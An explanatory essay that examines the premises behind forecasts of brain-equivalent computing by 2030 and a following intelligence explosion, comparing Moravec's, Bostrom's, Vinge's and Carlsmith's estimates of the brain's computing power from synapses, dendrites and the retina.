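# Forecasting brain-equivalent computing power by 2030 and the step to self-improving AI

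## The argument from brain-sized computers to self-improving AI

One way to forecast when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive is to estimate how much computing the human brain does, then extend the trend in computer hardware to the year when that much computing becomes affordable. Forecasters who use this method argue that AI able to improve itself will follow soon afterwards. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out early versions of the hardware part in the 1970s, and the forecast has been associated with the year 2030 since the 1980s.

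Taken apart, the forecast has five premises:

1. Some number of operations per second is enough to match the work of the human brain.
2. Hardware trends give a date when that number becomes affordable.
3. Human-level software follows soon after the hardware.
4. Human-level AI can do AI research.
5. The resulting feedback, in which better AI does better research, is strong enough to make progress accelerate.

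Premises 1 and 2 concern only hardware, and both could come true on schedule without anyone building an intelligent machine. Premises 4 and 5 are separate claims, though easily confused. AI could do good research while progress still slowed because each improvement was harder to find than the last. The full conclusion, including its date, requires all five premises. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

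### Operations, neurons and doublings

An operation is one elementary step of a computer, such as adding two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measures speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a step of arithmetic on numbers in a form like scientific notation. Moravec's older unit is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Brain-equivalent hardware is hardware fast enough, given the right software, to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. It also needs enough memory and fast enough connections, because without either, as Carlsmith points out, its arithmetic units sit idle.

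The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its long output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where a spike can release chemicals that act on the next neuron. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated a figure for premise 1 by counting signals at synapses, while Moravec scaled up from the retina.

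The basic part of a computer is the transistor, a tiny electrical switch. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. This is the original Moore's law. The forecast depends on price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed using the name "Moore's law" for that instead.

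The time a growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time, and it converts a gap in computing power into a number of years:

years = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available)

Bostrom's own numbers make a good example. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain was 100 trillion. The ratio is 67, or about six doublings, since 2⁶ is 64. With a doubling time of 12 months the gap closes in six years, at the start of 2004; with 18 months it takes nine years, to the start of 2007. (Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008.)

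If the brain estimate is ten times too low, computers will need another 3.3 doublings to match the brain, which will take between three and five years longer than forecast. A large part of the method's appeal is that even a bad error about the brain changes the date only slightly. This is true only while the doublings stay fast. If the doubling time stretched to four years, the same tenfold error would delay the date by 13 years.

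### Who argued for which premise

The idea of runaway self-improvement existed before anyone used hardware trends to predict when it would happen. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and later named it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

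Good's argument covers premises 4 and 5, but it starts with a machine already far beyond any human, so the machine's skill at machine design follows from the definition. Later authors start with a less capable machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This claim is harder to defend, because a machine that merely equals one human researcher has no obvious way to outdo the people who built it unless it is also faster, cheaper or easier to copy.

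In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and argued for premise 3 from the history of his own field. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. From 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, and programs that could read text and recognise speech soon appeared. Moravec concluded that weak hardware had held AI back and that software would follow once the hardware was available. He relied heavily on this correlation, which is suggestive but comes from one field over a few decades.

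Moravec's 1998 paper has no self-improvement step. He compared advancing computers to water rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks, and expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century". That would be about 2050, up to two decades after the date he gave for the hardware, so "soon" in premise 3 could mean a long time even to the forecast's best-known advocate.

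In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) connected hardware growth to self-improving AI. The steady improvement in hardware was his main reason to expect greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He argued that such intelligence would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. AI was one of four routes he described; the others were computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biology. He did not calculate the brain's computing power himself, and he was less confident than Moravec about premise 3. He expected many false starts in software, so that AI would arrive only on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

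In 2003 comments included in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge called software the strongest argument against the singularity, because people might have the raw computing power but never manage to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law for such a world, under which the effectiveness of software would grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what programs can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software effectiveness.

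Bostrom's paper has the most complete version of the argument. He estimated that human-level intelligence requires between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure by 2008 and the upper one by 2024. He thought AI laboratories might wait up to ten years longer for comparable machines. For the software, he looked to neuroscience. He thought neuroscientists might work out the brain's basic learning principles by about 2012, though he called this "a wild guess".

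The next step in Bostrom's argument was feedback, in which AIs would help build better AIs. Bostrom also gave two reasons why an AI at human level would not stay there. Faster processors would make it think faster even if nobody changed the software, and one AI could load skills that another had already learned, without repeating the training. Bostrom's argument needed these advantages because it started from human-level AI, while Good's started from a machine that already surpassed humans.

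Bostrom, who set out the argument most fully, wrote that he would outline the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize the forecast. Carlsmith counts Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts among the classic hardware-based ones, and notes that both men saw the obvious objection that the right software might be very hard to create, and answered it with further arguments. The publisher's blurb for Kurzweil's *The Age Of Spiritual Machines* gives 2020 as the date by which computers would surpass the brain in memory and computing ability. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil put the singularity at around 2045 and traced the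 exponential trend back from integrated circuits through transistors and vacuum tubes to relays and electromechanical computers. On this account, acceleration begins generations before any machine does research, so Kurzweil's argument depends less on the feedback in premise 5 than Good's or Vinge's does.

One can also expect an intelligence explosion without accepting the hardware argument. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an explosion but declined to predict when. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". People with this view can accept premises 4 and 5 and still regard a date like 2030 as meaningless.

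### Where the year 2030 comes from

The date goes back mainly to Moravec, who arrived at it twice with different inputs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his numbers changed:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for the brain | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
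| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two rows, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose tenfold, and the assumed budget fell tenfold. His forecast therefore required a hundred times more computing per dollar, yet the date hardly moved. He attributes this to new data from the 1990s, which showed computing costs falling faster than before. That may well be right, but it also means the date stayed near 2030 partly by luck, because the higher requirement and the faster fall in costs happened to cancel out.

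The choice of machine matters even more than the brain estimate. In 1998 Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that their successors would pass it in a decade. But he based his forecast on $1,000 machines, because he thought nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. Bostrom used the same brain figure but applied it to the best supercomputers, and so forecast 2004 to 2008. The two forecasts differ by more than twenty years because Moravec and Bostrom judged differently who would pay for the computer.

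Vinge's 2030 date refers to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, well past the point where hardware equals a brain. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He also reported little agreement about the hardware. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, he said, most participants accepted Moravec's view that parity was ten to forty years off (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which could leave the hardware ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take another fifty years at 18 months per doubling. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off first and the singularity might never come. In 2003 he still considered his original range reasonable.

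Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the date to a much wider audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build, in quantity, machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so the forecast assumes that computing power keeps doubling every 18 months for thirty years. Until the year before, Joy had believed that Moore's law might last only until about 2010. He changed his mind because of molecular electronics, a technology then still in the laboratory that would replace conventional transistors with individual atoms and molecules.

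Joy said that the coming computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it was a small step to robots making "evolved copies" of themselves. He worried much more about machines that multiply than about machines that do research, so his argument only partly matches premises 4 and 5. He was also unsure about the software, because he had learned from a career of struggling to make programs reliable that people tend to overestimate their design abilities.

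The 2030 forecast depends mostly on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and his chart of computing costs, so the three dates are not separate findings. Vinge cited Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, for both the hardware trend and how far computers were from matching the brain. Joy wrote that machines a million times as powerful would be sufficient "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", which takes their estimates of the brain's computing power on trust.

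## Estimating the brain's computing power by counting synapses

Anyone who estimates how much computing would match a brain first has to settle what the computer must do. It might have to:

- perform every cognitive task that a person can, by any method;
- run a model that works the way a brain works, with simulated neurons and synapses;
- emulate one particular brain, so that the copy behaves as its owner would;
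- perform the same tasks as a person with the least computing that any method would need, including methods nobody has thought of.

The forecast depends on how well an AI performs tasks. An AI that does research need not work like a brain internally, let alone like a particular researcher's brain. Emulating a brain is far more demanding, and it matters here mainly as a fallback if nobody can work out how to write intelligent software, since a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would itself be intelligent software.

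Carlsmith defines task performance by inputs and outputs. One example is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. A computer that can do this matches the brain on that task, whether or not it is conscious. He then looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for every such task, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have only ever seen one. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

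Carlsmith thinks nobody can say how much computing power is "equivalent" to the brain without first saying what the comparison is for, just as nobody can say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. He finds a difficulty with each way of making the question precise. If any method of matching the brain's abilities is allowed, the brain is only one example, so the minimum computing power needed cannot be inferred from it. If the method has to be brain-like, any particular standard for how brain-like looks arbitrary. If it has to be a method that engineers could actually find, the answer depends on what training can produce. Analogies with the specifications of ordinary computers either come down to one of these questions or raise new ones.

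So a forecaster who uses a "big enough" figure could overestimate or underestimate the hardware needed, because engineers might find methods more efficient than the brain's, or might find only less efficient ones. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, the true minimum is not far below what the brain uses.

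### Synapses, spikes and operations

The most common method is a multiplication:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. He assumed that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and that each signal contains about 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he reported as 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith did the same multiplication with ranges instead of single values.

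| | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Bostrom's inputs at 1 Hz | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Bostrom's figure is close to the top of Carlsmith's range only because differences in their assumptions roughly cancel out. Bostrom assumes that synapses receive spikes 100 times as often, while Carlsmith's high end assumes 20 times as many operations per spike and twice as many synapses.

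A firing rate of 100 Hz is almost certainly too high as an average. Some neurons can fire faster than this, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence about how much energy spikes use, in particular to Lennie (2003), who calculated an average of 0.16 Hz in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to Lennie, an average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

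Bostrom's other inputs give 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a firing rate of 1 Hz and 2.5 × 10¹⁴ at 0.1 Hz. Correcting the firing rate therefore lowers his estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, or seven to ten doublings of computer power. Uncertainty about the number of synapses changes the estimate by only a factor of ten. If the firing rate is 1 Hz or less, the largest remaining uncertainty is the number of operations per spike.

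The simplest answer is one operation per spike. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can model this by adding two numbers. The numbers need not be very precise. Carlsmith collects estimates of the information in a synapse that mostly run from under one bit to about five, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with the 32 bits of an ordinary FLOP. Bostrom's factor of five comes from assuming that each signal contains 5 bits, which measures information rather than the work a computer must do to process it. A single 8-bit addition could handle a 5-bit signal, so on this accounting the factor should be one.

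More than one operation may be needed because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over milliseconds. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOP to reproduce that response. Carlsmith raised this to 100 for his high-end estimate, to allow for complications he might have missed.

The method also implicitly assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations, however, update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes that arrive. Carlsmith considers this more an engineering problem than a feature of how the brain works. He may be right, but existing hardware does have this problem, since current neural networks also waste computation multiplying by zero.

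Many other people have done the same calculation. Merkle got 10¹⁶ in 1989, and Mead got the same a year later. Kurzweil's inputs in 1999 give 2 × 10¹⁶, and Tegmark suggested 10¹⁵ in 2017. The results Carlsmith collected range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, in somewhat different units, and differ mainly because people chose different synapse counts and firing rates. These estimates don't independently confirm one another, because they all rely on the assumption that a spike crossing a synapse is the right thing to count, and they would all be wrong if it isn't.

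### Testing an exaFLOP estimate

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives a much higher estimate, putting the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Ma and Guo simulated small clusters of neurons, most often five or ten at a time, and used the activity patterns to propose an architecture for the whole brain. They then calculated its computing power in two ways, both of which depend on assumptions that are hard to accept.

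One calculation repeats the synapse count, with 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, roughly one for each synapse. Ma and Guo assume that every neuron fires at 1,000 to 2,000 Hz, the fastest rate that the short recovery period after each spike allows. The result is 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same formula gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is what Carlsmith gets with one operation per spike at each synapse. Ma and Guo cite Lennie's energy study for the brain's power consumption, but on Lennie's figures a brain could not sustain even a hundredth of the firing rate they assume.

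The 6.24 exaFLOP/s comes from Ma and Guo's other calculation, which starts from memory. They estimated that the brain stores about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, assumed that it works through all of this every 50 milliseconds, and counted one operation for every three 64-bit numbers. The storage figure assumes that a neuron can distinguish moments as close together as the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they describe as the physical limit of time. Neuroscientists still debate whether the brain uses spike timing even at the scale of milliseconds. Putting the paper's "conservative" storage figure of 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which also relies on the Planck time, into the same formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, some 900 times less.

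Ma and Guo are reassured that their maximum lies just under a physical limit set by the brain's energy use. But a limit that rules out higher figures doesn't show that the brain comes close to it. The estimate gives no good reason to raise the range.

### What could raise the figure

The synapse count leaves out the work of calculating when each neuron fires. This might seem negligible, since neurons are at least 1,000 times scarcer than synapses. However, a simulation may have to recalculate the state of each neuron every millisecond, while a spike arrives at a given synapse only about once a second or less, and this makes up for the difference in numbers. Carlsmith works out what several models of a neuron would cost for 10¹¹ neurons:

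| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for currents through the cell membrane | 120 per 0.1 millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed neuron | About 10⁷ per millisecond | 10²¹ |
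| The detailed neuron model itself | Perhaps 10¹⁰ per millisecond | 10²⁴ |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model in neuroscience, are already more than the task requires, and has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree. He therefore uses the same range for firing as for synapses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding the two only doubles the estimate, to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the high end, which hardly matters at this level of precision.

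The last two rows of the table come from research on dendrites, the branching fibres where a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and produce their own spikes, but the simplest models treat them as wires that deliver signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

In a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith examines, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this complexity. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, explaining 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. When the researchers removed the currents that depend on NMDA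 receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The complexity therefore seems to come from what NMDA receptors do in dendrites.

The large network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of simulated time. If each step counts as two operations, one neuron requires 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and 10¹¹ neurons require 2 × 10²¹, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. This is the best concrete evidence for a very high requirement, but it has serious weaknesses. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how accurate such models are. They call their network's size an upper limit because a smaller one might do the same job. They also demanded accurate predictions of both voltage and individual spikes, which the brain's tasks may not require.

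A more basic problem is that a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane: predicting one may take a supercomputer, but nobody can use a hurricane as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by testing whether a single living neuron can be taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than simple models capture. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

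There is also a general argument that dendrites add little computation. Dario Amodei, another of the project's technical advisers, pointed out that dendrites form a tree, so a neuron cannot have more branches than inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated function that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each process 100 inputs in the same way before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

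The weakness of this argument is that its starting model already uses an operation for every input at every time step, while the synapse count includes operations only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs at 1 Hz receives about one spike per millisecond. If a computer also had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, the total could easily grow by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Some evidence suggests that simpler models may be enough. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model with a two-layer network, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. Carlsmith still considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing requires.

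Learning is another large uncertainty. A computer that matches people must be able to learn new tasks as well as perform familiar ones, and this takes additional computation. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so the estimates are based on methods it might use. Under Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running a fixed network. These estimates again fit Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

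He gives some physical evidence that learning needs no more computing power than this. Many of the chemical processes involved take seconds or minutes, and in adult mice only 3 to 5% of the spines on dendrites appeared or vanished over two weeks. But a slow change can depend on quantities that need constant tracking. If every synapse needed even one learning operation each millisecond, learning alone would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

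Other forms of signalling probably add less. To raise the total much, a process must require as much computing as everything already counted, and some processes can be vital to the brain yet take little computing to model. Neuropeptides, a class of signalling chemicals, affect whole populations of neurons, for example, but they take little computing to model because they spread slowly and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet.

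Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are roughly as numerous as neurons and may do some information processing. In zebrafish, one type appears to accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing and then to trigger a change in behaviour. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would at most about double the total. A glial cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are thought to be much rarer than chemical synapses. But a simulation might have to update them every millisecond, so they could add significantly to the total unless they are about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses.

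### What could lower it

The estimate from counting synapses could also be far too high. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, lists noise and redundancy among the main reasons. If many neurons do nearly the same thing, or if a large group varies together in only a few ways, a computer could model the group's behaviour without modelling each cell.

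The brain works normally despite noise, which suggests that much of the fine detail of its activity does not matter. A spike often fails to release any neurotransmitter at a synapse, and at some synapses the chance of release is below 10%. Random processes also shift the timing of spikes. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, adding a single spike completely changed the pattern of firing within half a second. If the brain's work depended on the exact pattern, such disturbances should ruin it. Coarser features, such as average firing rates, may therefore be enough for many purposes, although some senses clearly use precise timing.

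Researchers also understand what some small circuits do. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce a rhythm that controls its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced similar rhythms. A computer could perhaps generate the rhythm without simulating neurons. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use elaborate processes in its dendrites and cell body to compute logarithms, multiply and add, which a computer can do directly.

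These examples may not be typical, because researchers understand simple circuits first and the cortex may be harder to simplify. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, noted that its biological details help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, and that most computer models fail to reproduce this smooth switching.

The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers do not face. It is made of cells that must grow, feed and repair themselves inside a skull, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. An engineer without those constraints might do the same work with fewer operations. Carlsmith finds the arguments for estimates below his range more convincing than those for estimates above it, though he admits that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough for the brain's tasks than to show that they require that much.

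### The best guess and its uncertainty

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. His median estimate is also around 10¹⁵ for the type of brain model he thinks the evidence best supports. These judgements take into account cross-checks from the retina, energy limits and communication within the brain, as well as the synapse count.

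The gap between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ is about 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each. A forecast that uses only the central figure therefore ignores the range, the part of the estimate that could change the date most.

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, presents the probabilities as personal judgements. He consulted more than 30 experts but did not seek a representative sample, and he warns that people sympathetic to low estimates may have been more likely to be included. Much of the disagreement among the experts comes from their starting points. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof that they can leave something out. The available evidence is not enough to satisfy either group.

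Neuroscience may not be able to tell for some time which details a model of the brain can safely omit, because knowing every part of a system does not necessarily reveal how it works. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, which they could observe and alter as they liked. They found interesting patterns in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. Researchers have much poorer access to a living brain, and they do not know what task most of its circuits perform, so they can hardly tell which details matter to that task.

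### Emulating a whole brain

A project to emulate a particular person's brain has less freedom to simplify. It must preserve that person's memories, skills and habits, and the builders may not know where the brain stores them. The usual reference is the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing needed at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures:

| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
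|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome (the small molecules in each cell's chemistry) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants seemed to agree that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The computing power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, or about 35 years of growth at 18 months per doubling. The participants were probably not typical of neuroscientists, and the figures are rough. Carlsmith notes, for example, that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons does not fit the method they used elsewhere, which would give 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ components × 10 operations each × 1,000 steps a second).

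Builders of large brain simulations have reached similar numbers. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Their program updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived, so it already avoided some unnecessary computation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram also estimated 10¹⁸ for a very detailed simulation, and in 2018 he put a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules at about 4 × 10²⁹. His two figures differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude because they describe different levels of detail.

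More computing power alone would not produce a working emulation at any of these levels. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the animal, told him that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Researchers still knew too little about what the worm's neurons and connections do. Processing speed was not the main obstacle, since even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, 302 neurons would need only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

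## Checking the estimate with the retina, energy limits and communication

Counting synapses gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming that a spike crossing a synapse is the right thing to count. Forecasters have tried to check this range in three ways: by scaling up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, by working out how much computing the brain's energy supply allows, and by comparing how fast brains and computers move information.

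### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do similar work. Its output leaves through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, calculated as follows:

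1. A million patches require a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

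The first three steps hold up fairly well. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot vision figures to be accurate. But besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjusts to the light level and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. A program that did all this would need more than 1,000 MIPS, though nobody has worked out how much more.

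The fourth step is much weaker. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec himself called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Even the size of the retina is uncertain: Moravec put its mass at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. There is also no obvious reason to scale by size. Carlsmith works out what other choices would give:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Operations per second for the brain |
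|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Number of neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Number of synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² |

Moravec preferred to scale from the retina to the brain by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, objected that the retina and brain are built differently. He preferred to scale by neuron count, which lowers the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100.

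The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while the cortex has denser connections and many loops. The retina is specialised for one set of tasks, has to be transparent and fit inside an eye, and probably changes less with experience. This last difference matters most, because a vision program with fixed instructions includes no computing for learning. Moravec replied that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several of the retina specialists Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

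Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

Moravec offered chess as supporting evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but had no measurement of it. If the brain were equivalent to a computer running 10¹⁶ instructions a second, the match would imply an efficiency of 1/3,000, and nothing known about Kasparov makes that less plausible.

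### Neural-network models of retinal cells

Later researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of real ganglion cells, and these networks need far more computing than Moravec's programs. Carlsmith uses two of these studies. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander cells watching natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at above 0.7, close to the limit of 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different type of network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

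Carlsmith calculates that the salamander network implies about 10⁷ FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the primate network about 10⁸, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1,000 instructions per second per cell. At those rates, a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Applying the multipliers in the table gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

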